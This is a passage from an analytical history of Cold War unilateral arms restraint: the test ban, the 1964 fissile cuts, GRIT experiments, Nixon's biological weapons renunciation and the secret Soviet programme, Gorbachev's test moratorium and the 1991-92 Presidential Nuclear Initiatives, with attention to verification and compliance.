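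China gave both leaders another motive. It was developing nuclear weapons, and its quarrel with Moscow had become public. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties broke down in Moscow in July 1963, as the test ban negotiations were succeeding. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, but the Americans still saw an advantage in the split. A 1965 State Department paper, cited in a companion volume on test bans by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), listed worse relations between Moscow and Beijing among the benefits of a complete ban.

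Fear of war and worry about China explain why the two leaders wanted an agreement better than GRIT does, but they are less useful for explaining why it took until July 1963. Private talks failed in January, when memories of the Cuban crisis were fresher. The United States and Britain had been offering an atmospheric ban without inspectors since August 1962, and Khrushchev accepted one only after Kennedy's speech. In late July, the day after the treaty was initialled, he told Harriman that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the Office of the Historian. Some of this was probably flattery of an American guest, but he also asked for more statements like it. The speech and the small steps around it probably helped two leaders who already wanted a deal to reach one quickly, but they probably would not have worked in 1961.

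### The fissile material cuts of April 1964

The two governments next tried parallel action on matters where a treaty would have required inspectors. When Khrushchev suggested an agreement to reduce foreign troops in Germany, American officials proposed that each side act without one and let the other follow. Diplomats called this "mutual example". The Soviet Union announced a cut in military spending shortly after Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy, and Johnson then announced one too.

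In January 1964 Johnson also announced cuts in the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The United States would produce 25% less enriched uranium and close four plutonium reactors. He offered to shut more if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

The Soviet Union did not want the inspections. On 2 March its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a reply that ignored an American suggestion about visiting closed plants. According to the Office of the Historian, he remarked that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". A week later Johnson proposed a joint announcement, and American officials worried when Khrushchev was slow to respond. Khrushchev's answer arrived on 17 April, three days before Johnson's planned speech.

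On 20 April Johnson announced that the United States would cut plutonium production by 20% and enriched uranium production by 40% over four years, counting the earlier reductions. The Soviet promise was much vaguer. Khrushchev said in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors. He gave no figure for uranium-235 because he wanted to base the Soviet cut on total NATO production and did not know France's plans. He told Johnson that this was "not a disarmament measure".

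Britain offered even less, as the government told the House of Lords on 21 April that it was already winding down military plutonium production (UK Parliament, 1964). One peer thought Britain might appear to be dragging its feet. Another, Lord Henderson, pointed out that any of the three governments could reverse its decision at will and that nobody had arranged supervision or inspection.

The United States volunteered some evidence of its cuts by publishing details and placing one of its closed reactors under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Soviet Union did not do the same. American intelligence could probably detect a large new plant, but measuring the output of an existing one was harder. In a later memorandum to Defense Secretary Clark Clifford, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the United States could not accurately determine the type and rate of Soviet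 production.

By mid-1965 the United States had closed the four reactors, three at Hanford in Washington State and one at Savannah River in South Carolina, and had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Soviet record is harder to judge. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Moscow had stopped building the two reactors. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) lists one plutonium reactor that started up after the pledge, at Seversk in Siberia in 1966. It may have been one of the two, or Moscow may have cancelled a different pair.

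Soviet plutonium production rose from about 1.9 tonnes in 1963 to 3.1 tonnes in 1964 and 4.3 tonnes in 1967, according to the sum of Diakov's estimates for the three production sites. Much of the increase came from reactors that the Soviet Union had built by April 1964. One old reactor restarted that month after a renovation that raised its average power from about 600 to 900 megawatts. The increase did not break the pledge, because Khrushchev had promised to stop building two reactors and had said nothing about total plutonium production.

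The uranium promise is even harder to assess. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) found that a new centrifuge plant at Novouralsk increased that site's enrichment capacity by about 40% between 1964 and 1966. Another site started its first centrifuges in June 1964, two months after the announcement. But enrichment plants also made fuel for submarines and power stations, so greater capacity doesn't prove that the Soviet Union made more uranium for warheads.

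The United States held much larger stocks of fissile material and could comfortably slow production, while the Soviet Union was still trying to catch up. An American offer to stop while ahead was therefore less generous than it looked, and a precise Soviet cut would have been a greater sacrifice. The parallel announcements nevertheless pleased both leaders, whose private messages included what the U.S. State Department called "self-congratulatory notes" about the cutback. Chinese officials said that Washington had deceived the Soviet Union, according to a report to the National Security Council quoted by the Office of the Historian.

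Khrushchev wanted to apply mutual example to troops next. He offered to withdraw some Soviet forces from East Germany if the United States withdrew some from West Germany, provided that the West German army did not grow to replace them. That condition would have required Washington to restrain an ally that already disliked the thaw. The idea had made no progress by October 1964, when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power.

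### Laboratory games and Cold War statistics

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold spent years testing GRIT in the laboratory. In a 1978 study, he and Michael Collins had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, alone or in small groups, against what was in fact a programmed strategy. In the GRIT version, students received messages that stated an intention to cooperate and announced the opponent's next move, which the program then made. Other versions copied the students' last move or cooperated half the time. GRIT produced more cooperation than either, from groups as well as individuals.

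Later experiments tested GRIT under harder conditions. Lindskold, Pamela Walters and Helen Koutsourais (1983) selected students with a competitive style of play and found that GRIT could win cooperation from them too. Lindskold, Brian Betz and Walters (1986) let the game turn hostile before switching the program to conciliation, and cooperation recovered. These results suggest that honest announcements increase cooperation beyond what the moves achieve alone. But the students saw every move at the end of each round, so they knew at once whether a promise had been kept. In 1964 neither government could see the other's plutonium output, and a broken promise could have endangered its country's security, a risk the students did not face.

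The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocity in the behaviour of real governments. For *Three-Way Street* (1990), they used collections of news reports about dealings between the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. Each event had a score that ran from hostile to cooperative. They then estimated how far one country's past behaviour predicted another's. In simplified form, the equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union is:

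A(t) = a + b × A(t − 1) + c × V(t − 1) + error

A(t) is American behaviour in the current period, V(t − 1) is Soviet behaviour towards the United States in the previous period, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. A positive b means that American policy tends to continue as before. A positive c means that the United States answered Soviet cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. The full model used more past periods and included China, which made it less likely that an American response to China would be mistaken for a response to the Soviet Union.

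Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity between the superpowers, but also considerable inertia. In their simulations, sustained cooperation drew a better response than an isolated gesture, which supports Osgood's advice to continue for some time without an answer. The data record governments' publicly observed actions, so they are less informative about secret compliance. Osgood's advice is also politically difficult to follow. Kennedy's administration began to hesitate after about four months, even though Moscow was responding.

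## 1969 to 1987: two pledges that the rival did not match

Kennedy and Johnson each got some response from Moscow, though sometimes a vague one, but two later pledges went unmatched. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them while secretly expanding its own programme. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing.

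### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare, according to the text of his statement in the Meselson Archive. The United States would limit its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and the Pentagon would work out how to dispose of its stocks of biological weapons. Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, which his first statement had not clearly covered.

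The United States gave up little of military value by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's scientific advisers reported that biological agents acted slowly, stored badly and had unpredictable effects. Army trials on land and at sea had suggested that a large attack would work, but the country already had a huge nuclear arsenal to deter such an attack. Participants in a National Security Council meeting that November judged the weapons' value for retaliation "not great". They wanted to keep chemical weapons, which they considered more useful, and Nixon renounced only the first use of those.

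Nixon also had political reasons to act. Other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a policy review. The CIA had warned in 1964 that many poorer countries could acquire some biological or chemical weapons, so a superpower had good reason to discourage them from doing so. Nixon himself seems to have cared little about the subject. Bidgood and Revill note that he was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

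The United States tried hard to show that it was keeping its word. It began destroying its stocks in 1971, with American and foreign journalists watching. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the conversion had hardly begun and that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. Even an empty laboratory would have been weak evidence, because the work could have moved elsewhere. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists at compulsory briefings that the American programme was continuing. A Russian academic, Sergei Rogov, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what Washington did to prove them.

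Part of the American government was also undermining the pledge. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that after November 1969 the two agencies used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it had not influenced Moscow's decisions. However, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summary of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, suggests that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief.

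### A convention without inspectors

Britain had proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this at first, but in August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that its position was changing, and in March 1971 they were studying a Soviet draft treaty. The two superpowers presented identical texts in August 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons.

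Leitenberg points out that the British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site compliance checks. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. Bidgood and Revill suggest that the two governments saw the convention partly as a stepping stone to the nuclear arms talks, which mattered more to them. In 1972 Nixon's renunciation still looked like a great success, because a unilateral step had helped produce a worldwide ban in less than three years.

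### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated, and some military officials wanted to abandon it because Soviet nuclear forces were growing stronger. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have helped the officials' case, but they lost the argument.

One of the most influential people on the Soviet side was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West in genetic engineering. A military programme was the surest way to fund the research. Former weapons scientists credited him with saying that officials would refuse to pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, was also keen to expand it.

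The two men could point to threats abroad. Soviet planners thought the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops along the border in 1969. In 1970, the lead article in an American army journal was about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only people of certain races. Such an article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, so Smirnov and his colleagues may well have taken it as evidence of American policy. The documents behind the Soviet decision are still secret, and Zilinskas reconstructed much of this account from interviews with scientists who were not present when the decision was made.

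According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. The new programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some belonging to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and others to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

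American satellites could photograph the buildings but not what people were growing inside them. The same tanks and scientists can produce bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes this as a problem with any country that has large pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries. Because microbes multiply, a plant on standby also didn't need a large stockpile that might have attracted attention. The Soviet government kept the programme secret even from most of its own officials. Zilinskas writes that it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal. Even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the military planned to use their work.

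### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin's admission

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumours of a germ accident that October. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, when nobody had known to look for clues to an accident. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

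The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies rejected this but disagreed about what the accident proved. According to the Office of the Historian's 1980 *Intelligence Assessment*, most of them thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved, but thought there was too little evidence that the site was still producing weapons.

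Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA and had doubts. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk remembered nothing unusual. Other scientists noted that even if anthrax had leaked, it might have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

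Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, the direction the wind was blowing shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. People from the weapons programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Experts still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated less than a gram, which defensive research could explain, while American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds.

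Defectors gave Western governments much clearer evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a large Biopreparat institute, escaped to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. In March 1990 the two governments formally asked Moscow to end it, and they raised the matter as many as fifteen more times by July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

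Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that an accident at a weapons facility had caused the deaths. He banned the programme that spring. According to the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2013), Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected that autumn and revealed that the programme had been even larger than American officials thought.

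In September 1992 Russia told the United States and Britain that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes, according to a joint statement published by FAS. Russia also agreed to let visitors into its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits broke down in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed to visitors. Outsiders had much better access to the Biopreparat sites, because American and European programmes were helping to convert them to civilian work and could see what the scientists were doing.

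The Soviet Union had broken a binding treaty, which made cheating illegal but gave other countries no way to see inside its laboratories. About 14 years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. In the earlier game theory example, restraint fails once detection takes seven years, if each period lasts a year.

Nixon's pledge also gave the Soviet Union little reason to fear retaliation in kind, the threat that sustains restraint in that example. The United States had decided that it did not need biological weapons, and it did not resume making them when it learned of the Soviet programme. The damage to the United States was limited for the same reason, since it still had its nuclear deterrent. Europe and China were more exposed, since Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could reach them but not any part of the continental United States except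 Alaska.

### Gorbachev stops testing

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, as the superpowers were opening new arms control talks in Geneva. The talks made slow progress, and he hoped a halt in nuclear testing would help. In June he proposed a joint moratorium to President Ronald Reagan. On 28 July he told Reagan the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too.

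The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev renewed the moratorium anyway. He did so in January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, in May in a speech about the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and again in August. In January 1987 he extended it until the next US test, which came in February. The Soviet halt had lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

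This came close to what Osgood had recommended, except that he wanted unanswered steps to stay small. This step put the Soviet Union at a growing disadvantage, because American weapons designers kept collecting data that their Soviet counterparts could not.

The United States could observe the moratorium far better than it could observe Soviet biology. Since the 1950s, seismologists had become much better at distinguishing underground tests from earthquakes. In July 1986 the Soviet Union allowed American scientists working with a private environmental group to install seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. Monitors might still have missed very small explosions, and they could not detect preparations for a sudden return to testing as easily. But Washington had good evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped its normal testing, and it declined to stop its own.

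### Why the Reagan administration refused

A joint halt would have come at a bad time for the United States because it would have interrupted more American work than Soviet work. Reagan had begun a large nuclear build-up in 1981, including the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet modernisation had started in the late 1970s and was slowing down. Bidgood and Revill cite the Russian arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, who counted only one new Soviet strategic programme in the 1980s.

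Reagan also wanted to protect the Strategic Defense Initiative, his research programme on shooting down missiles. One proposed weapon was a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, so its designers needed nuclear tests. American officials suspected, with some reason, that Gorbachev's moratorium was meant to stop such work. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that test limits could hold back American directed-energy weapons, which include lasers.

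Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests" and was asking the United States to stop before it could catch up. Some officials believed that Moscow had tested unusually often just before the deadline. The suspicion was reasonable at first, particularly as Khrushchev had made his offer in March 1958 straight after a Soviet test series. It became less convincing as the halt went on, because a recently finished series could more easily explain five months without tests than 19.

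Khrushchev's return to testing in 1961 was another reason for caution. Jack Matlock, who later became Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many officials were determined "never to be taken in again" by an unverified moratorium. They were more cautious than the history justified, since the United States had been able to detect the resumption and respond to it.

The way Gorbachev made his offer also irritated Washington. His letter arrived one day before the Soviet news agency TASS published the announcement. American officials called it a "grandstand call", and Matlock wrote that Moscow usually published an offer that quickly when it did not expect agreement. After receiving the letter, the administration likewise hurried to announce a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada. TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

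The United States would probably have rejected Gorbachev's test moratorium even if he had proposed it more politely. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and that argument applied to any moratorium, however well the Americans could monitor it. The weapons build-up and the missile defence programme also meant that the United States would have given up more in the short term by stopping. Nixon had faced almost the opposite situation in 1969, when he could give up biological weapons with little sacrifice but had no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

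### Delayed effects and the Joint Verification Experiment

The moratorium did improve the Soviet Union's reputation. Goldstein and Freeman thought it had promoted a peaceful image of the country among the American public, US allies and a few Reagan officials. Alan Collins argued that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. But the moratorium's effect on reputation is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's other actions at the time, including his wider disarmament proposals.

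It also helped bring nuclear testing back onto the agenda. American and Soviet experts held six meetings on the subject in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full negotiations by the end of the year and to proceed in stages, starting with verification.

The immediate problem was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but which neither side had ratified. To enforce it, each country had to measure the size of the other's explosions as well as detect them. Explosions of the same size produced a stronger seismic signal in the rock at the main Soviet site than in Nevada, so an American who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test could mistake a legal explosion for a violation.

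American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites in January 1988. Later that year they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while a team from the other measured it. The American team used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster, so the scientists could calculate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations. They could also compare the result with seismic readings of the same explosion and use the difference to correct their seismic estimates for local rock.

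The experiment helped both governments ratify the treaty in 1990, along with a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Bidgood and Revill partly credit the moratorium with reviving the discussions. But in September 1984, almost a year before Gorbachev stopped testing, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, and his administration had wanted better verification of the existing treaties all along. The outcome was closer to the American counteroffer than to Gorbachev's original proposal, since both countries could continue testing underground, up to 150 kilotons.

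## 1991 and 1992: the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and bring the navy's ashore. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are intended for use on or near a battlefield. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October with similar cuts, and in January 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts. These pledges, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, conclude that they nevertheless produced deeper cuts than any nuclear treaty.

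### Four announcements in four months

The weapons Bush promised to destroy included about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 warheads for short-range Lance missiles in Europe, plus another 400 shells and warheads in the United States (Koch 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). The navy would destroy about half its tactical nuclear weapons and store the rest, including its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles. Bush also took all long-range bombers off alert, so they no longer stood loaded and ready to take off within minutes. He called on the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but did not make his own conditional on a reply.

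| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirmed |
| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all | Confirmed |
| Air-defence warheads | None left | Store, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Tactical naval weapons | Bring ashore, destroy about half | Bring ashore, destroy some | Destroy a third |
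| Tactical air force weapons | No cut to existing weapons | Store, if the US did too | Destroy half |
| Long-range bombers | Off alert | Off alert | No exercises with more than 30 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Older ones off alert, mobile programmes cancelled | 503 off alert, small mobile missile cancelled | Earlier reductions to treaty limits |

Bush's second announcement, on 28 January 1992, dealt only with long-range forces. He capped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft and ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of new warheads for submarine missiles. He also offered to scrap the Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman missile and remove about a third of US submarine warheads if the former Soviet republics gave up all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Within a year this offer had become START II, a treaty that never entered into force.

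The Soviet reply matched Bush's measures most closely on tactical weapons. Some of the Soviet steps on long-range forces changed little. Soviet bombers, for example, were already not routinely on alert. In late October, Gorbachev told Bush that 503 missiles with 1,154 warheads were to come off alert (*Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps*, 1991). But the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of them, according to a US intelligence brief in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. Gorbachev kept 36 rail-based launchers at their bases but made no such promise about road-mobile missiles. On the American side, too, the Minuteman II missiles that Bush took off alert were already due for elimination under START I, and Koch calls that step "purely symbolic".

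### How many weapons went

Each government knew its own stocks but had only a rough idea of the other's. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), US analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads. They expected Gorbachev's unconditional steps to destroy 4,000 to 9,000 of these and send another 1,300 to 2,800 naval warheads into storage.

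Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reproduces later estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University. He estimated that the US arsenal fell from 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and that the Soviet, later Russian, arsenal fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. By these figures, the two countries together withdrew between about 17,000 and 23,600 weapons. Sokov and Potter give a total of at least 25,000, which is above Handler's range.

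The American figures are imperfect as well. Handler noted that the United States had supposedly owned 850 Lance warheads, but documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The best official number covers the whole US stockpile, including long-range weapons, which fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) gives the Initiatives most of the credit for that decline.

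Some critics think the weapons would have been retired anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian ones would have become obsolete, and the United States had retired several tactical systems before Bush's announcement. This is probably true of many of the older warheads, but it doesn't explain the speed of the withdrawals. By July 1992 the United States had removed all its tactical weapons from South Korea and all but some air force bombs from Europe. According to the Director of Central Intelligence's analysts, the Soviet Union had been reluctant to give up its ground-launched weapons because it hoped to trade them for cuts in Western aircraft. Without Bush's announcement, Moscow would have had a reason to keep them during negotiations.

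### Why both governments wanted the cuts

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but US officials had been unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and US intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Bush said publicly that he did not think the risk of an attack had risen. The greater worry was that the Soviet Union would break up and leave nuclear weapons in several new countries. Tactical warheads were the most troubling because they were small, widely scattered and easier to move.

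Some of this fear was out of date, because the Soviet military had already begun moving tactical warheads out of most of the republics. But Moscow was worried too. Sokov and Potter describe an Azerbaijani opposition movement's attempt to seize nuclear weapons. Koch adds that Ukraine and Belarus were more likely to hand over warheads if Russia was going to destroy them rather than add them to its own arsenal.

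Both governments were short of money. Earlier in September the US Senate had voted against funding two mobile missiles and a new missile for bombers, and Bush cancelled all three. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, estimated that this would save $20.2 billion over the life of the programmes, though not much in the short term. Bidgood and Revill cite an estimate by Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. They think the savings may have helped persuade sceptical officials in Moscow. Gorbachev's advisers also considered giving up nuclear bombers altogether, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

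Many American commanders were glad to lose the weapons. Some countries would not let ships carrying nuclear arms into their ports, and the safety procedures burdened the crews. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered nuclear artillery expensive and unreliable, and the Gulf War early that year had shown what accurate conventional weapons could do. Short-range missiles in West Germany had also lost their purpose, because after German reunification and the end of the Warsaw Pact they would have exploded on the territory of an ally or a former enemy that now wanted good relations.

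Both countries had also nearly finished modernising their nuclear forces. Reagan's build-up was largely complete, and Bidgood and Revill found no sign that the Soviet Union still had new strategic missiles or bombers in development. But Gorbachev cancelled a small mobile missile in his speech, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how much the state of weapons programmes influenced either leader.

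Most of the cuts were worth making for the United States even if Moscow did not reciprocate, and Bush gave up little that his commanders wanted. This made the first step much easier, but it also makes the Initiatives weaker evidence that reciprocity can sustain restraint that requires serious sacrifice.

### Three weeks of secret drafting

Bush asked for proposals at a meeting on 5 September. The next morning Brigadier General Gary Curtin, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the START talks, gathered officers from each service. At first they wanted to hold some weapons back to trade later, as negotiators normally would. Curtin told them that Powell wanted cuts the United States could make immediately, and the group had a package within days. The State Department heard about it only shortly before the speech. CIA experts supplied figures on Soviet forces without knowing what they were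 for.

The officers had proposed eliminating all the navy's tactical weapons, but Cheney's civilian staff wanted to keep a large share in storage, and Cheney settled on destroying about half. His staff also added the public call for the Soviet Union to reciprocate. The White House and the military had hoped for a Soviet response but had planned only American steps.

The secrecy probably helped by giving opponents little time to organise. When Powell suggested scrapping nuclear artillery that spring, Cheney and all four service chiefs had opposed him. By September everyone involved understood that the president had made up his mind.

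On the day of the speech, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow, and Bush then spoke with Gorbachev by phone for about half an hour. They agreed on what Bush would say that night about the likely Soviet response. Bush also called Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control initiative before. Eight days later, an American team arrived in Moscow to argue for a positive reply, and Soviet officials handed the team's leader the text of Gorbachev's speech.

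The personal briefings contrast with 1985, when the Reagan administration complained that Gorbachev had rushed to publish his test moratorium. But Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice, less than the day Gorbachev had given Reagan. The good relationship between the two leaders and the size of the American cuts probably mattered more than the briefings. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier, which presumably made his offer easier to accept. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine.

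### What each side could see

On 28 September, crews at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota taxied their B-1 bombers away from the alert area. By the end of the day, no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years. This promise was relatively easy to check because satellites can photograph aircraft on an airfield. It was also easy to reverse, although the Air Force had not returned bombers to alert when Koch wrote about it in 2012.

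The warheads were much harder to track. Most of the weapons that could fire them could also fire conventional ammunition, so a gun or a ship looked the same from outside whether or not it had a nuclear role. US analysts could count about 9,000 nuclear-capable artillery pieces in active Soviet units, but their highest estimate of tactical warheads was twice their lowest. Without knowing the size of the stockpile, they could not check a promise to destroy a third or a half of it.

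The two governments had not agreed on what "central storage" meant either. American officials assumed that Soviet naval warheads would go to depots far from the ships. By November 1991 US analysts were already unsure of this, and of whether the large depots had enough room. The Russian military turned out to mean that the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate would look after the warheads wherever they were, and some of its stores were on naval bases.

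A navy can quickly return a warhead to a ship from a store beside the dock, which leaves the other side little time to respond. In 2007 the head of the directorate, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia no longer kept tactical weapons on ships or submarines but could put them back "if necessary". The United States had kept the same option by storing its Tomahawks, which it did not decide to retire until 2010.

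### How the pledges faded

Gorbachev's government also proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, according to Sokov and Potter. The United States was not ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Cheney and his staff disliked formal arms control because they thought governments kept weapons during negotiations to have something to concede. This was a good argument for acting before any talks began, but a weaker one against writing down definitions and numbers afterwards.

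In October 1991 the two governments agreed to send each other progress reports. The first ones were detailed, but the Russian reports became less informative and eventually the exchange stopped. In 1997 the two sides began to share the percentages by which they had cut their stocks, through a council of NATO and Russia. The percentages were of limited use without a starting figure, and the sharing ended in 1999 after the war in Kosovo.

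Within a year or two of the announcements, American officials seriously doubted that Russia was keeping its promises, and Russia's replies did little to reassure them. In 2000 its diplomats told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. In 2004 they said the work was "almost complete" and that a lack of money and dismantling capacity was holding it up. Six months later the Russian foreign ministry described the Initiatives as a goodwill gesture, not an obligation. In 2007 Verkhovtsev announced that Russia had eliminated all its ground-launched warheads and had cut its tactical arsenal by 75%, more than the 64% Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised.

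Sokov and Potter think Russia probably completed the promised cuts two or three years after saying it was no longer bound by them. The United States had finished in 2003, five years behind its original schedule. Outsiders cannot determine whether Russia complied in full because they have no baseline figures or inspections. Even with both, they could still disagree because the wording on storage is vague.

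In February 2018 the Russian foreign ministry changed its position again, saying that the Initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". There is still no legally binding limit on either country's tactical weapons. Russia has deployed newer missiles, such as the Iskander, that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. Sokov and Potter saw no reason in 2018 to believe that the nuclear versions had been deployed, but they could not rule it out.

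The Initiatives took three weeks to draft and just over a week to answer, a tiny fraction of the time START I took. In return for this speed, both governments accepted promises that either could reinterpret or disown without notice. The physical cuts outlasted the promises, since Russia kept destroying warheads after it stopped acknowledging any duty to do so. The reports depended on continuing goodwill and stopped when relations worsened.

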